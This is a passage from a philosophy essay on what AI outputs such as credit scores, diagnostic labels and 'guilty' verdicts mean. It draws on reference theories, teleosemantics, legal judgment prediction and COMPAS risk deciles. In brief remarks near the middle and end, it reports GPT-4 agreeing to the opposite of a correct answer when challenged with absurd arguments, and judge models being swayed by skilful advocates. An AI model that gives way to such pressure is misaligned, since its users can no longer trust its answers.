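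What some outputs refer to depends on where the program is used. Cappelen and Dever describe Lockdown, a system that judges whether it is safe to go outdoors. It outputs "safe" for Albert in Oslo and "unsafe" for Beth in Stockholm, and the two outputs don't conflict because each is about the user's own city. Suppose a bank in Oslo, which counts borrowers as defaulting after 90 days without a payment, sends its credit model to a bank in Austin that uses a limit of 60 days. When the model outputs "will default" in Austin, that might mean default by the Oslo definition or by the definition of whichever bank is using the model. Cappelen and Dever leave open what determines whether an output depends on context like this.

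In another of their cases, engineers start with a network that recognises Pacific black ducks. They feed its weights and a description of an eider's colouring into a second program, which changes the weights so that the network recognises eiders instead. The converted network works well, though nobody has trained it on photographs of eiders. If the conversion preserved reference, the output would still refer to Pacific black ducks and would nearly always be false. It seems better to say that the engineers have given the output a new anchor. Kripke's account allows this, since a baptism can use a description.

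Drift is harder to judge because nobody chooses the new category. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps looking for patterns in new patients' data after its initial training and adjusts its categories. Eventually it disagrees with many of its original labels. It may have become better at detecting cancer than the people who labelled the cases. It may have found a medically sounder category, if "cancer" turns out to lump together conditions that doctors should separate. Or it may now respond to a medically pointless pattern in blood chemistry.

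The original labels cannot show which of these has happened. If the detector disagrees with them on 80 of 1,000 cases, its measured accuracy is 92% in every scenario. To find out, doctors would have to re-examine the 80 patients. If the detector proves right about 70 of them, it has become better at detecting cancer. If it is right about only five, researchers could investigate whether the patients it groups together respond to the same treatments. A shared response would suggest that the detector has found a sounder category.

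If the original training permanently fixed the output's meaning, the output is still about cancer after the drift. This is a welcome result if the detector has started tracking the wrong thing, because doctors who read "cancer" on the screen can say that it is wrong. It is less attractive if the detector now tracks a sounder category, since some of the cases it correctly picks out would count as errors.

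Kripke's account has a similar difficulty with names. *Historical causal theories*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a causal theory must explain how a name's reference can change even though the original dubbing stays the same. For example, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Koch describes two proposals. Gareth Evans holds that a name refers to the main causal source of the information people associate with it, which can change. Michael Devitt holds that a name can have many groundings, so later contact with a thing can also tie the name to it.

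Devitt's idea suits regularly retrained systems. If a bank retrains its credit model every year and switches from a 90-day definition of default to a 60-day one, records using the new definition gradually outnumber the old. For a few years there might be no fact about which definition the output follows, but it could eventually come to represent default by the new one.

Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many questions about copying and drift have no predetermined answer, and that the right answers will depend on decisions people make as they get used to these systems. This is a significant concession for a theory meant to explain what outputs mean now. It matters less for a classifier whose weights stay fixed after training, because the supplier can change how it classifies only by releasing a new version, and can then say what the output should represent.

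### A language model asked for a verdict

A court clerk could also give a case file to a general-purpose language model, with no special training, and ask it to answer "guilty" or "not guilty". Nobody has coded cases as guilty for this purpose, so Cappelen and Dever's kind of anchoring does not apply directly. If the answer has a definite meaning, that meaning most likely comes from the word "guilty" itself, which people used many times in the texts the model learned from.

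Koch argues that names and many general words keep their usual reference when a language model produces them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* objects to externalists that Kripke requires an intention to defer to earlier speakers. Koch replies that Kripke introduced this requirement to exclude people who take a name and use it for something else, such as someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon". In Koch's view, speakers need the intention only when they first adopt a name. Afterwards they use it more or less automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. A language model makes no such decisions, and its developers built it to continue the uses in its training data, so its design preserves reference as a person's intention would.

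Koch extends the argument to words for natural kinds, such as "tiger", and social kinds, such as "money", whose meaning people can fix by pointing to examples. The argument probably applies to "guilty" too, though this is less obvious because legislators define crimes in writing and lawyers learn the definitions. Words with definitions also pass from speaker to speaker, and a reporter who could not define burglary can still write that someone is guilty of it.

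Green doubts that language models use words the way the people who wrote their training texts do. A person can look at a beach ball and call it red, for instance, which a model without perception cannot do. Koch answers in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that the model only has to continue the practice of using the word, by whatever mechanism. On Kripke's account, people don't need to be able to recognise the things they refer to either.

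Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that any chain of communication connects the writers to the model. Training treats their posts only as data about which sequences of words are probable. Wheeler compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it makes no difference that Kant and A. J. Ayer meant something by their sentences. The comparison is not very close, because counting "and" produces a number, whereas training makes a language model able to produce "guilty" where a writer would have used it.

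Wheeler still thinks that a language model's sentences can be true or false because of what its designers intended. A thermostat's reading of 70.3°F is true if the thermostat is working as its makers intended. Similarly, developers designed language models to give true answers to questions.

This explanation is limited for verdicts, because developers of a general-purpose model may never have thought about them, and the developers' intention that its answers be true assumes that "guilty" already has a meaning. The clerk who writes the prompt can be more specific. If the clerk instructs the model to answer "A" when the file shows that the defendant took the money and "B" when it does not, that description gives "A" a meaning in that exchange that it did not have in the training texts.

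Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, offers two other accounts of how words could keep their meaning. One adapts Evans's distinction between the producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers deal directly with the thing named and can add information about it, while consumers rely on producers, as everyone who uses the name "Aristotle" today does. Grindrod classes language models as consumers. Evans also required an intention to take part in the practice, but Grindrod's version omits this requirement.

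In the other account, the philosopher Ruth Millikan says that people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. This function gives the word its meaning whenever it helps explain why the word appears. The function does not explain why an ant's trail happens to spell a word. Grindrod suggests that it does help explain a language model's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use the word.

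On either account, "guilty" would keep its public meaning when a language model produces it. But Grindrod also argues that learning to predict the next word does not give a model's internal states any function that involves the world, since the same training could produce fluent text in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. The word "guilty" might therefore be about guilt even if the state that produced it was not. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that inheritance connects a model's words to earlier human uses but does not explain what kind of internal organisation lets this connection guide the model's behaviour.

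A model could produce a meaningful "guilty" without tracking guilt at all, just as Martha could refer to Obama while knowing nothing true about him. This gives a defendant reason to worry. The output's inherited meaning makes it false if the defendant is innocent, but is not evidence that it is true.

If a model's words get their meaning from its training texts, they also get their ambiguities from those texts. Green suggests that if the texts often use "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, the name is ambiguous when the model uses it. The context usually makes clear which man the name refers to, but sometimes there may be no fact of the matter. Similarly, a prompt that asks only whether the defendant "is guilty" may leave open whether the answer is about committing the crime or being convicted of it.

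Further training can make the problem worse. If developers fine-tune the model by continuing its training only on past verdicts, the output then has two histories: the public use of "guilty", often for people who committed crimes, and labels recording whom juries convicted. For an innocent person whom a jury would convict, it matters which history gives the output its meaning, and Kripke's account has no rule for which should take priority.

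## Do purpose and use settle what training leaves open?

When an output's history points to two properties, its purpose may help settle which one it means. A smoke alarm responds to burnt toast as well as to fires, but people install it to warn of fires, so an alarm set off by toast is false. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that apply this idea to content in general. They hold that a state's content depends on its function, or on the function of the systems that produce and use it.

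Most of these theories explain functions through selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a thing's function is roughly what it or earlier things of its type were selected for doing. A diseased pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Functions therefore allow for error in a way that a network's fixed responses do not. If an output of 1 has the function of marking defaulters, it is wrong whenever it marks someone who will repay, even if the network does this consistently.

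*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as artificial selection that gives a model's weights functions, much as evolution gives functions to organs. The comparison is loose, because gradient descent adjusts one network rather than choosing among many. But some philosophers count learning as selection, and Justin Garson argues that a process can select things by retaining some and not others, even if it copies none of them.

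### One output and three borrowers

Suppose a bank trains a network on past loans, each labelled by whether the borrower defaulted within two years. The network responds mainly to one pattern in the account records, a balance that falls almost to zero before each payday. When the network outputs 1, the bank refuses the loan.

On Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal's meaning depends on the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers. When a beaver senses danger it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped beavers survive when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if many splashes are false alarms. *Teleosemantics* (2016) likewise says that the behaviour of the monkeys that hear an alarm call determines what the call means. At the bank, the consumer is the procedure that refuses a loan when the classifier outputs 1. The bank has kept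 this procedure because it prevented losses, so on Millikan's theory 1 means that lending to the applicant would lose money.

On Karen Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents the feature of the environment that the system producing it has the function of responding to. When a frog snaps at a fly, its visual state represents something small, dark and moving, whereas for Millikan it represents frog food. Training strengthened the network's response to low balances because that response lowered the loss, so on Neander's theory 1 means that the applicant's balance runs low before payday. It cannot mean that the applicant will default, since a default next year cannot cause an output today.

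Nicholas Shea ties meaning to the correlation that explains a system's success at its task. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains that, on this view, systems can get their functions from learning and design as well as from evolution. If the network's task is to pick out people who will default within two years, the correlation between an output of 1 and such defaults explains its success, so 1 means "will default within two years."

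Suppose the network outputs 1 for three applicants whose balances run low before payday. Ines would repay on time, and the bank would make a profit. Tom would default after 18 months, but the bank would recover the debt by selling his house and still make a profit. Rosa would pay for two years and then default, at a heavy loss to the bank.

| Applicant | Millikan: "would lose the bank money" | Neander: "has a low balance before payday" | Shea: "will default within two years" |
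|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | false | true | false |
| Tom | false | true | true |
| Rosa | true | true | false |

These philosophers developed their theories mainly for minds and brains, so the results depend on how the theories are applied to a bank. Shea's theory depends especially on how the task is described. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze, where wall texture is irrelevant to finding food but useful for finding a place to climb out. Similarly, if the network's task is described as protecting the bank's profits rather than predicting defaults, Shea's theory gives the same answers as Millikan's.

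Fred Dretske found a comparable problem in certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that point to magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them upwards to their deaths. Either the magnets have then misrepresented where the sediment is, or they have correctly represented the local direction of magnetic north. Evolution favoured the magnets because they led bacteria to the sediment, but they did this by responding to magnetism, so both descriptions of their function seem right. The network likewise picks out defaulters by responding to low balances. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* gives this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to teleological theories.

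Millikan and Neander can each resolve the indeterminacy, but in opposite ways. Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's answer with an example about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some kimu detect red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's brain state means that there are no snorf nearby, and nothing in their brains represents red. But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk towards it. Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu. She replies that if states could represent only what causes them, a tortoise could not think that there is food ahead, because it cannot see that something is nutritious.

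The bank could face a case like the red flag. Suppose a popular new app moves people's spare cash into savings just before payday, and the network then outputs 1 for thousands of reliable borrowers. On Neander's theory these outputs would be true, because the balances are low. An engineer who wants to know how the network works may find that interpretation useful, but the bank would regard the outputs as mistakes, and Millikan's theory explains why.

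Millikan's theory also risks making content too specific. Eating a fly benefits a frog only if the fly carries no infection and no crow is waiting nearby, but it would be odd if the frog's visual state represented all this. Similarly, refusing a loan helps the bank only if no court punishes the refusal, but the classifier's output of 1 surely doesn't represent anything about courts.

### Wasps and pigeons

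Trained animals make it easier to separate the purposes of a signal's producer from those of its users. Cappelen and Dever discuss a sniffer wasp, trained to react to a particular smell. Suppose trainers give a wasp sugar water whenever it smells an explosive, and security staff later use its reactions to search luggage. If the wasp is the consumer, its reaction means something like "food here". If the staff are the consumers, it means that there is an explosive. When the wasp reacts to a bomb and gets no sugar, the reaction is false on the first reading and true on the second.

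Real pigeons raise the same problem. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, describe teaching pigeons to sort images of benign and malignant breast tissue. A bird looked at an image on a touchscreen and pecked one of two coloured buttons. It got a food pellet if it chose correctly; otherwise it got no food and saw the same image again until it pecked the right button. After training on 24 images at a given magnification, the birds also sorted new images accurately.

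Levenson and colleagues varied which side the correct button was on, so a peck on the left counted as "malignant" for some birds and "benign" for others. The peck therefore doesn't determine what it means. Neither does the reward. When the researchers tested the birds on new images, they gave the birds food whichever button they pecked, so that the birds would not learn the answers. If a pigeon pecked "malignant" for a benign sample, nothing had gone wrong from the bird's point of view, but the researchers still counted an error. As *Pragmatist Intelligence* notes, the birds had no concept of illness or diagnosis, and people evaluated their behaviour by external criteria.

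The pigeons failed at a harder task, sorting suspicious masses in mammograms. They learned the training images but could not sort new ones, which suggests that they had memorised individual pictures. Correct pecks earned food during training in both tasks, so if those rewards fixed content, pecks at masses and pecks at tissue samples should be equally good candidates for meaning "malignant". Neander's theory can distinguish them, because the birds responded to general features of the tissue samples but only to particular pictures of masses.

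A classifier is a weaker candidate than a pigeon for having purposes of its own. Food keeps a pigeon alive, but a lower loss does nothing comparable for a network. If use fixes the content of a classifier's output, the relevant users are most plausibly outside the network.

### Where could a classifier's function come from?

Cappelen and Dever also use functions to explain predication, the step by which an output applies a property to a person. A spreadsheet might contain "Lucie" in one cell and "high risk" in another without classifying her as high risk. Following Scott Soames and Peter Hanks, Cappelen and Dever treat predication as an act. They propose that an act counts as predication because its function is to produce judgments that guide action. On this proposal, SmartCredit's output applies "high risk" to Lucie if its function is to make the bank treat her as high risk. If a clerk had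 attached another customer's records to her application, the output would still be about Lucie, because she is the person the bank would refuse.

Mścisławski (2022) reviews Cappelen and Dever's book in *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?* and sees it as a strong advantage that this account does not depend on how a system works inside. The account does depend on where the system's function comes from, and Cappelen and Dever consider three possible sources.

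One source of a classifier's function is its designer's aims, which also give a corkscrew its function. These aims have the advantage of giving a classifier a function on its first day, before anyone has benefited from using it. But the people involved may have different aims. The supplier may want to sell software, its programmers to lower the model's loss, and the bank to avoid bad loans. Like Pat's intentions, the designers' aims already have content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of the most basic kind of content cannot rely on such aims without circularity. A theory of what credit scores mean can still rely on them, because it doesn't have to explain how people's aims get their content.

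A classifier might instead get its function from whatever keeps it in existence. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped animals survive, and people also keep or drop software because of what it does. But their reasons for keeping a credit model may have little to do with risk. Suppose a supplier offers several versions of a model each year, and branch managers renew whichever one brings the fewest complaints. After some years, the remaining model's "high risk" output could have the function of picking out people who don't complain when a bank refuses them.

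The third source is the combined system of people and software. A bank lends money, and its classifier has a job within the bank, as a heart has a job within a body. This fits well with Millikan's theory and with how people use credit scores. It also implies that two copies of a program could differ in content. A bank might use a 1 to avoid losses, while a debt charity might use the same output to find people who need help. The charity's 1 would be correct for anyone in financial trouble, including people whose loans would be profitable.

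In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that functional theories presuppose some of what they seem to explain. Wu accepts that natural selection requires no prior content. But selection alone does not make a state a representation, since teleosemantics also requires other parts of the system to use the state as a guide. Wu holds that a system organised this way already represents things. Teleosemantics can therefore explain why a state has one content rather than another, but not how anything came to represent in the first place.

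A supporter of Millikan could deny that the organisation has to be representational. The consumers in her theory don't need to be able to think, and a frog's prey-catching system may just be a mechanism that moves the tongue. Wu's argument also doesn't rule out using teleosemantics to decide whether a 1 means "will default" or "has a low balance", because Wu criticises it only as an account of how representation originates. A bank's staff already have thoughts about loans, so we can find out what a 1 means without explaining where those thoughts came from.

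Wu's definition of representation raises doubt about whether the network represents anything on its own. It requires that an error count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. After training, nothing in a network with fixed weights registers that a borrower it marked as safe has defaulted. The bank registers the default by losing money and perhaps by retraining the network. The bank and its software together therefore fit Wu's definition better than the software alone.

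### From default to profit

Purposes can change while the word on the screen stays the same. Cappelen and Dever describe a bank that first trains its system on whether borrowers default, then on whether they default in a way that costs the bank a lot, and finally on overall profit. Suppose the system answers "yes" or "no" to each application, and that 1,000 applicants fall into four groups:

- 800 would repay, at a profit to the bank.
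- 60 would repay so early that the bank would lose a little money.
- 40 would default, but the bank would recover the debt and make a profit from fees.
- 100 would default at a heavy loss to the bank.

To keep the example simple, suppose that each version of the system learns its task perfectly. The version trained on default says "yes" to the 860 people who would repay. The version trained on costly default adds the 40 whose debts the bank would recover, which makes 900. The version trained on profit drops the 60 who would repay too early and says "yes" to 840. The number of errors each version makes depends on what "yes" means:

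| Training signal | Errors if "yes" means "will repay" | Errors if it means "will not default at a heavy loss" | Errors if it means "will be profitable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Costly default | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Profit | 100 | 60 | 0 |

If the original training permanently fixed the meaning of "yes" as "will repay", the system has gone from no errors to 100. If each round of training gave "yes" a new meaning, no version has made any errors. On Millikan's theory, "yes" could instead have meant "will be profitable" from the beginning, if the bank has always kept its lending system because of the profits. In that case, retraining has reduced the errors from 100 to none.

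Some facts do not depend on what "yes" means. Between the first version and the last, the answer changes from "yes" to "no" for 60 people, all of whom would have repaid, and from "no" to "yes" for 40.

If "yes" means that the loan would be profitable, the output may describe the loan rather than the applicant. A loan's profitability depends partly on what the bank pays to borrow money. If that cost rises, an applicant could go from a "yes" to a "no" while their income, debts and habits stay the same. On this reading, an applicant who takes "no" as a judgment of their reliability has misunderstood it.

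### Choosing the theory that gives users most knowledge

Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from Timothy Williamson for choosing between theories of meaning. In 2007 Williamson argued that the correct theory of what a person's words and thoughts refer to is the one on which that person knows the most. Suppose a guest at a party watches a stranger and wrongly concludes that he is a Danish dentist with twins. On Williamson's principle, the guest's beliefs are about the stranger, because the guest can see him and knows at least where he is standing. A principle that maximized true beliefs instead of knowledge might imply that they are about a distant man who fits the description, even though the guest has had no contact with that man and so knows nothing about him.

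Cappelen and Dever focus on the knowledge of the people who interpret a credit system's outputs, rather than the system's own. People use these systems to learn things, whether or not the systems know anything. They conclude that the best theory of what the outputs mean is the one that gives their interpreters the most knowledge.

In a case about bitcoin speculators, training leaves open which of two properties the output represents, and they use the principle to decide between them. In a case of this kind, a bank's past records might include no bitcoin speculators, so the labels fit both "high risk" and "high risk or a bitcoin speculator". The system flags 200 new applicants, including ten speculators. All 190 non-speculators are high risk, but only six of the speculators are. All 200 outputs are true if they mean "high risk or a bitcoin speculator", but only 196 are true if they mean "high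 risk".

A principle that counted true outputs would favour the longer reading. But a bank that does not know which applicants speculate would then learn only that each of the 200 is either high risk or a speculator. The shorter reading gives it more useful information about 196 of them. If this information counts as knowledge, a principle that counts knowledge favours "high risk", and the system was wrong about four speculators. However, the bank cannot tell which four outputs are false, so it may not know that any particular applicant is high risk. The principle needs a way to weigh informative claims against safer ones.

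It also tends to favour claims about risk over predictions. Suppose 5% of borrowers with a certain score default. If a loan officer takes the score to mean "will repay", the officer will be right about 95 borrowers in 100. Many philosophers would deny that the officer knows any particular borrower will repay, just as someone with a lottery ticket does not know before the draw that it will lose. But the officer can know that each borrower belongs to a group with a 5% risk of default.

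Another difficulty is that people want to know different things. A loan officer may want to know whether a loan will be profitable, and Lucie whether she can afford a mortgage. If the principle applied to each of them separately, 550 would mean one thing to the officer and another to Lucie. If Lucie then denied that she was a poor risk, she might not be contradicting the bank. Mścisławski reads Cappelen and Dever's chapter on names as implying that what an output is about depends on the interpreter's aims.

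Cappelen and Dever could reply that the principle selects a general theory of meaning, which applies to every user alike. A score of 550 would therefore not change its content whenever someone new looked at it. But a theory that gives people the most knowledge overall may not settle a tie, such as the one about bitcoin speculators, in the way that helps a particular bank.

The principle could also hide errors. For example, SmartCredit might learn from prejudiced assessors to give self-employed people low scores. A user who took every score to represent what an assessor would have said might gain more knowledge than one who took it to represent creditworthiness, because more of the scores would be true. The principle would then count an unfair score as correct. To avoid this, Cappelen and Dever could give more weight to knowledge that people care about, such as whether a borrower will repay.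 But the content of a score would then depend heavily on people's interests, which may differ between a bank and its customers.

Kim, in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, accepts the principle and argues that it implies that language models' outputs mean nothing. Kim assumes that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong on a similar basis. In tests from 2023, GPT-4 often gave a correct answer and then agreed to its opposite when challenged with an absurd argument. It could also state a mathematical theory correctly and then fail to apply it to simple questions. Users do not know all the situations in which the model is unreliable, so Kim concludes that they gain no knowledge even from its correct answers. If so, assigning meanings to the outputs does not increase anyone's knowledge, and by the principle the outputs have no meaning.

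The evidence is old, and the language models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4. Kim allows that outputs could become meaningful once researchers have found the situations in which models fail. But it would be strange if a sentence printed in 2023 could not have a meaning until researchers finished their tests. Researchers also count some of GPT-4's answers as false in these tests, which is a problem for Kim because an answer without content cannot be false. Kim could say that only the English sentences were false, but then the outputs have at least the meaning of those sentences.

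Hattiangadi and Schoubye also think language models' outputs are meaningless, but in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* they hold that people can gain knowledge from them. If they are right about that, Kim's argument fails. The argument also applies less strongly to a loan classifier than to a chatbot, because the classifier answers one question about one kind of case and the bank can check how often it is right. The classifier could still be unreliable in ways nobody has noticed, because groups such as the bitcoin speculators are missing from the bank's records.

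Cappelen and Dever apply Kripke's account to "high risk", a theory of mental files to names, and a functional theory to predication. In a review, Mścisławski objects that they do not sufficiently justify these changes of theory or say whether a theory they move on from has failed for good or just needs more work. Mścisławski also criticises them for never explaining what they mean by content.

Using several theories together is partly defensible, because a name, a predicate and the act of joining them may need different explanations. But the theories can also conflict. Anchoring and function both bear on what "yes" means at the bank that switched from default to profit, and they can imply different answers about whether its errors rose or fell. Knowledge maximisation might favour "will be profitable" as the meaning of "yes" in the final version, since this makes all 1,000 answers true. If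 the bank's letters still said that applicants were refused because they were unlikely to repay, that interpretation would not help the 60 people who would have repaid.

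## What does "guilty" or "high risk" say when a machine produces it in court?

A bank can choose what it uses a "yes" for, but the law already determines what a court uses "guilty" for. Even so, a machine's output of "guilty" in court could still mean that the defendant committed the crime, that the evidence meets the standard of proof, that a court would convict, or that the defendant is hereby convicted.

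Suppose the police charge Omar with stealing a van, which he did steal. The only evidence is that a neighbour saw a man of Omar's height in the dark. That does not prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, but the local judges are careless and would convict him on it. His trial is next month. If a program prints "guilty" today, the output does not convict him, and whether it is true depends on what it means. It is true if it means that Omar took the van or that the local court would convict him, but false if it means that the evidence is sufficient.

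How someone would check the output also depends on what it means. Whether Omar took the van depends on what happened that night. Whether the evidence is sufficient depends on what is in the file, so new security camera footage could change the answer. Whether a court would convict him depends on the judges, so a new judge could change that answer too.

### What only a court can do

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin argued that people use some sentences to do things as well as to describe them. His examples include the verdicts of juries and umpires. When a cricket umpire gives a batsman out, the batsman is out, even if the umpire misjudged the catch. A conviction likewise takes effect even if the defendant is innocent. But Austin noted that an official finding still claims to be correct on the evidence, so an umpire who misjudged the catch was still wrong.

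Acts of this kind work only if the right person carries out an accepted procedure in the right circumstances. A spectator who shouts "Out!" does not end the batsman's innings, even if he had a better view than the umpire. For the same reason, a program could be right about every defendant without convicting any of them. A legislature could change this by passing a law that treats a printout as a conviction, which would then apply even if the program were very inaccurate.

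Judges who use AI at present keep that authority. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes "simulated judgments", in which a language model helps write the opinion while a human judge keeps control of the decision and responsibility for it. A draft that ends with "guilty" therefore has no legal effect until the judge issues it. *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports an American appeal court's remarks about a judge who had told a newspaper about using AI as an adjunct to work on an election case. The court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". Requiring a judge to issue the ruling does not prevent that substitution, because a draft the judge has barely read has the same legal effect once signed.

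### Forecasting a ruling and recognising one

Researchers have trained many systems on court records to do legal judgment prediction, which *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023) defines as predicting the outcome of a judicial decision from the relevant facts and laws. In criminal cases, a system may predict the charge, the relevant law or the length of the sentence. The training labels record what courts decided rather than what defendants did. If training gives these outputs their meaning, "guilty" most plausibly means that a court would convict.

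The accuracy figures therefore measure how often a program agrees with the courts, not how often the courts were right. *Predicting Brazilian court decisions* (2019), for example, reports 79% accuracy on 4,043 cases. The most common of the three outcomes accounts for 2,415 of those cases, so a program that always predicted it would agree with the courts 60% of the time.

It may also be unclear which court the output is about. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) asks whether "outcome" refers to the initial ruling or to the result after all appeals. Suppose trial courts convict 1,000 people and appeal courts overturn 50 of the convictions. For those 50 people, "a court would convict" is true only of the trial court.

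Judges in the same court can also differ. *The Judge Variable* (2025) uses models trained on individual judges to challenge the practice of ignoring who is judging. Suppose a system trained on all the judges' rulings gives a defendant a score of 0.6. In such cases, every judge might convict 60% of the time, or 60% of judges might always convict while the others never do. The score is the same either way, but the difference matters to a defendant who knows which judge will hear the case.

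A more basic problem is that many systems only recognise a ruling in text written afterwards, which Masha Medvedeva and colleagues distinguish from forecasting it. Citing Medvedeva's work with McBride, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) says that many studies rely on information available only with the decision, such as the opinion itself or the facts as the court found them. A judge who writes that a witness "was evasive and twice changed her account" has probably already decided not to believe her. A system could become very accurate by learning to connect such sentences with acquittals, but it would be useless to a defendant deciding before trial whether to plead guilty.

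Deleting the ruling from the text may not be enough. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024) covers decisions of British employment tribunals, and its task has four outputs: "claimant wins", "claimant loses", "claimant partly wins" and "other". The researchers call the task prediction because they removed explicit information about the outcome and kept only the facts and claims. But if the facts come from the tribunal's own decision, the tribunal has already chosen which facts to mention and whose version to accept. "Claimant loses" may then mean only that the tribunal that wrote this account ruled against the claimant. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* instead represents each case by the sequence of documents the parties filed and the court issued, so one can ask what someone could have predicted while the case was pending.

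The same study cites Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 defined the law as a prediction of what courts will do. On that definition, a perfect forecast of rulings would be a perfect guide to the law. The definition suits a lawyer advising a client, but a judge who asks whether the evidence proves theft is not trying to predict their own decision. If a judge convicted Omar because a program forecast a conviction, the forecast would come true however weak the evidence was.

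### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges responded to sympathy more than GPT-4o did. In a lecture covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner called the AI a formalist, meaning a judge who sticks to legal rules.

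Whether GPT-4o did well depends on what its answer means. If a vote to uphold the decision means that the law supports it, ignoring a sympathetic portrait of the defendant looks like a merit. If the vote means that real judges would uphold the decision, ignoring the portrait is a source of error, because the judges in the earlier experiment were influenced by it. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) quotes a passage in which Posner and Saran suggest that judges' departures from the rules may be a strength. If so, a model could be right about what the rules require and still reach a worse decision than a judge.

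*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* studies sentencing rather than verdicts. It compares the sentences that 123 retired judges chose in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those chosen by GPT, Gemini and Claude. Some prompts included worked examples, some did not, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. The paper measures accuracy against the judges' average sentence.

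An average can be an odd standard of correctness. Suppose half the judges would impose two years and half would impose eight. A model that always answers "five years" is correct as an estimate of the average sentence but wrong as a forecast of what any particular judge would impose.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests 20 models or set-ups as judges, with other models of differing ability as advocates. Courts are supposed to respond to good arguments, but if a more skilful advocate can change an output from "not guilty" to "guilty" on the same facts, the output does not reliably indicate whether the defendant committed the crime.

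Paar (2026) argues that a judge needs social skills to find the facts and legal skills to assess them, and must also give reasoned justifications. Paar thinks AI falls short in all three. Models newer than GPT-4o may apply the law considerably better. But the experiments with invented cases are a poor test of any model's fact-finding, because the researchers wrote the facts in advance and nobody had to find out whether a witness was lying. The results are therefore evidence of whether a model can apply the law to given facts, but hardly any evidence of whether its "guilty" would match what a real defendant did.

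### What a COMPAS score ranks

Judges use programs such as COMPAS, developed by the company Northpointe, to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its reports show risk as bars on a scale from 1 to 10, with high bars labeled "high".

The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains how the software arrives at these numbers. It first calculates a raw score. For violent reoffending, it multiplies each of five items by a weight and adds the results. The items are the person's current age, age at first arrest, and scores for past violence, past non-compliance, and problems with work and education. The software then compares the raw score with those of a norm group, a large sample of offenders whom Northpointe has ranked by raw score and divided into ten roughly equal parts, called deciles. For general reoffending,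 the eighth decile of the combined norm group covers raw scores from just above 0.2 to 0.4, so a raw score of 0.3 becomes an 8. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

An 8 therefore means that the person scored higher than about 70% of the norm group. It does not mean that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending, or any other particular chance. If every offender became half as likely to reoffend but their ranking stayed the same, their deciles would too. The guide warns that if the norm group consists of highly violent offenders, a low decile does not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence. The eight available norm groups include men in jail and women on probation, so the same answers could give someone an 8 compared with people on probation and a 5 compared with prisoners.

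The label attached to a score depends on the scale and on the agency using it. A decile score of 5 is "medium" on the scale for reoffending, "highly probable" on the scale for substance abuse and "unlikely" on the scale for financial problems. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of answers to agencies' questions, says that agencies can also move the boundaries between labels. For violence, a rural community might start "high" at 7, while a city might keep it at 8 or consider 9. If the city chose 9, a person with an 8 would be "high risk" in the rural community and "medium risk" in the city.

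Northpointe's documents describe the predicted outcome in different ways. For the general scale, the guide defines it as a new misdemeanour or felony *offence* within two years of the assessment, while the answers to agencies describe it as any *arrest* for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. The guide also reports tests of COMPAS scales against other outcomes, including returns to prison and, in two Michigan studies, convictions. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) defines a scale for violent felonies as the likelihood of an arrest within three years.

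Most of the evidence that the ranking works is about arrests. New York's criminal justice agency, DCJS, studied 16,303 people who began probation in 2009. The proportion who were arrested again rose with each decile. This supports the claim that a higher decile means a greater chance of arrest, but it supports a claim about offending only if arrests are a good guide to offences.

### How the courts read Eric Loomis's score

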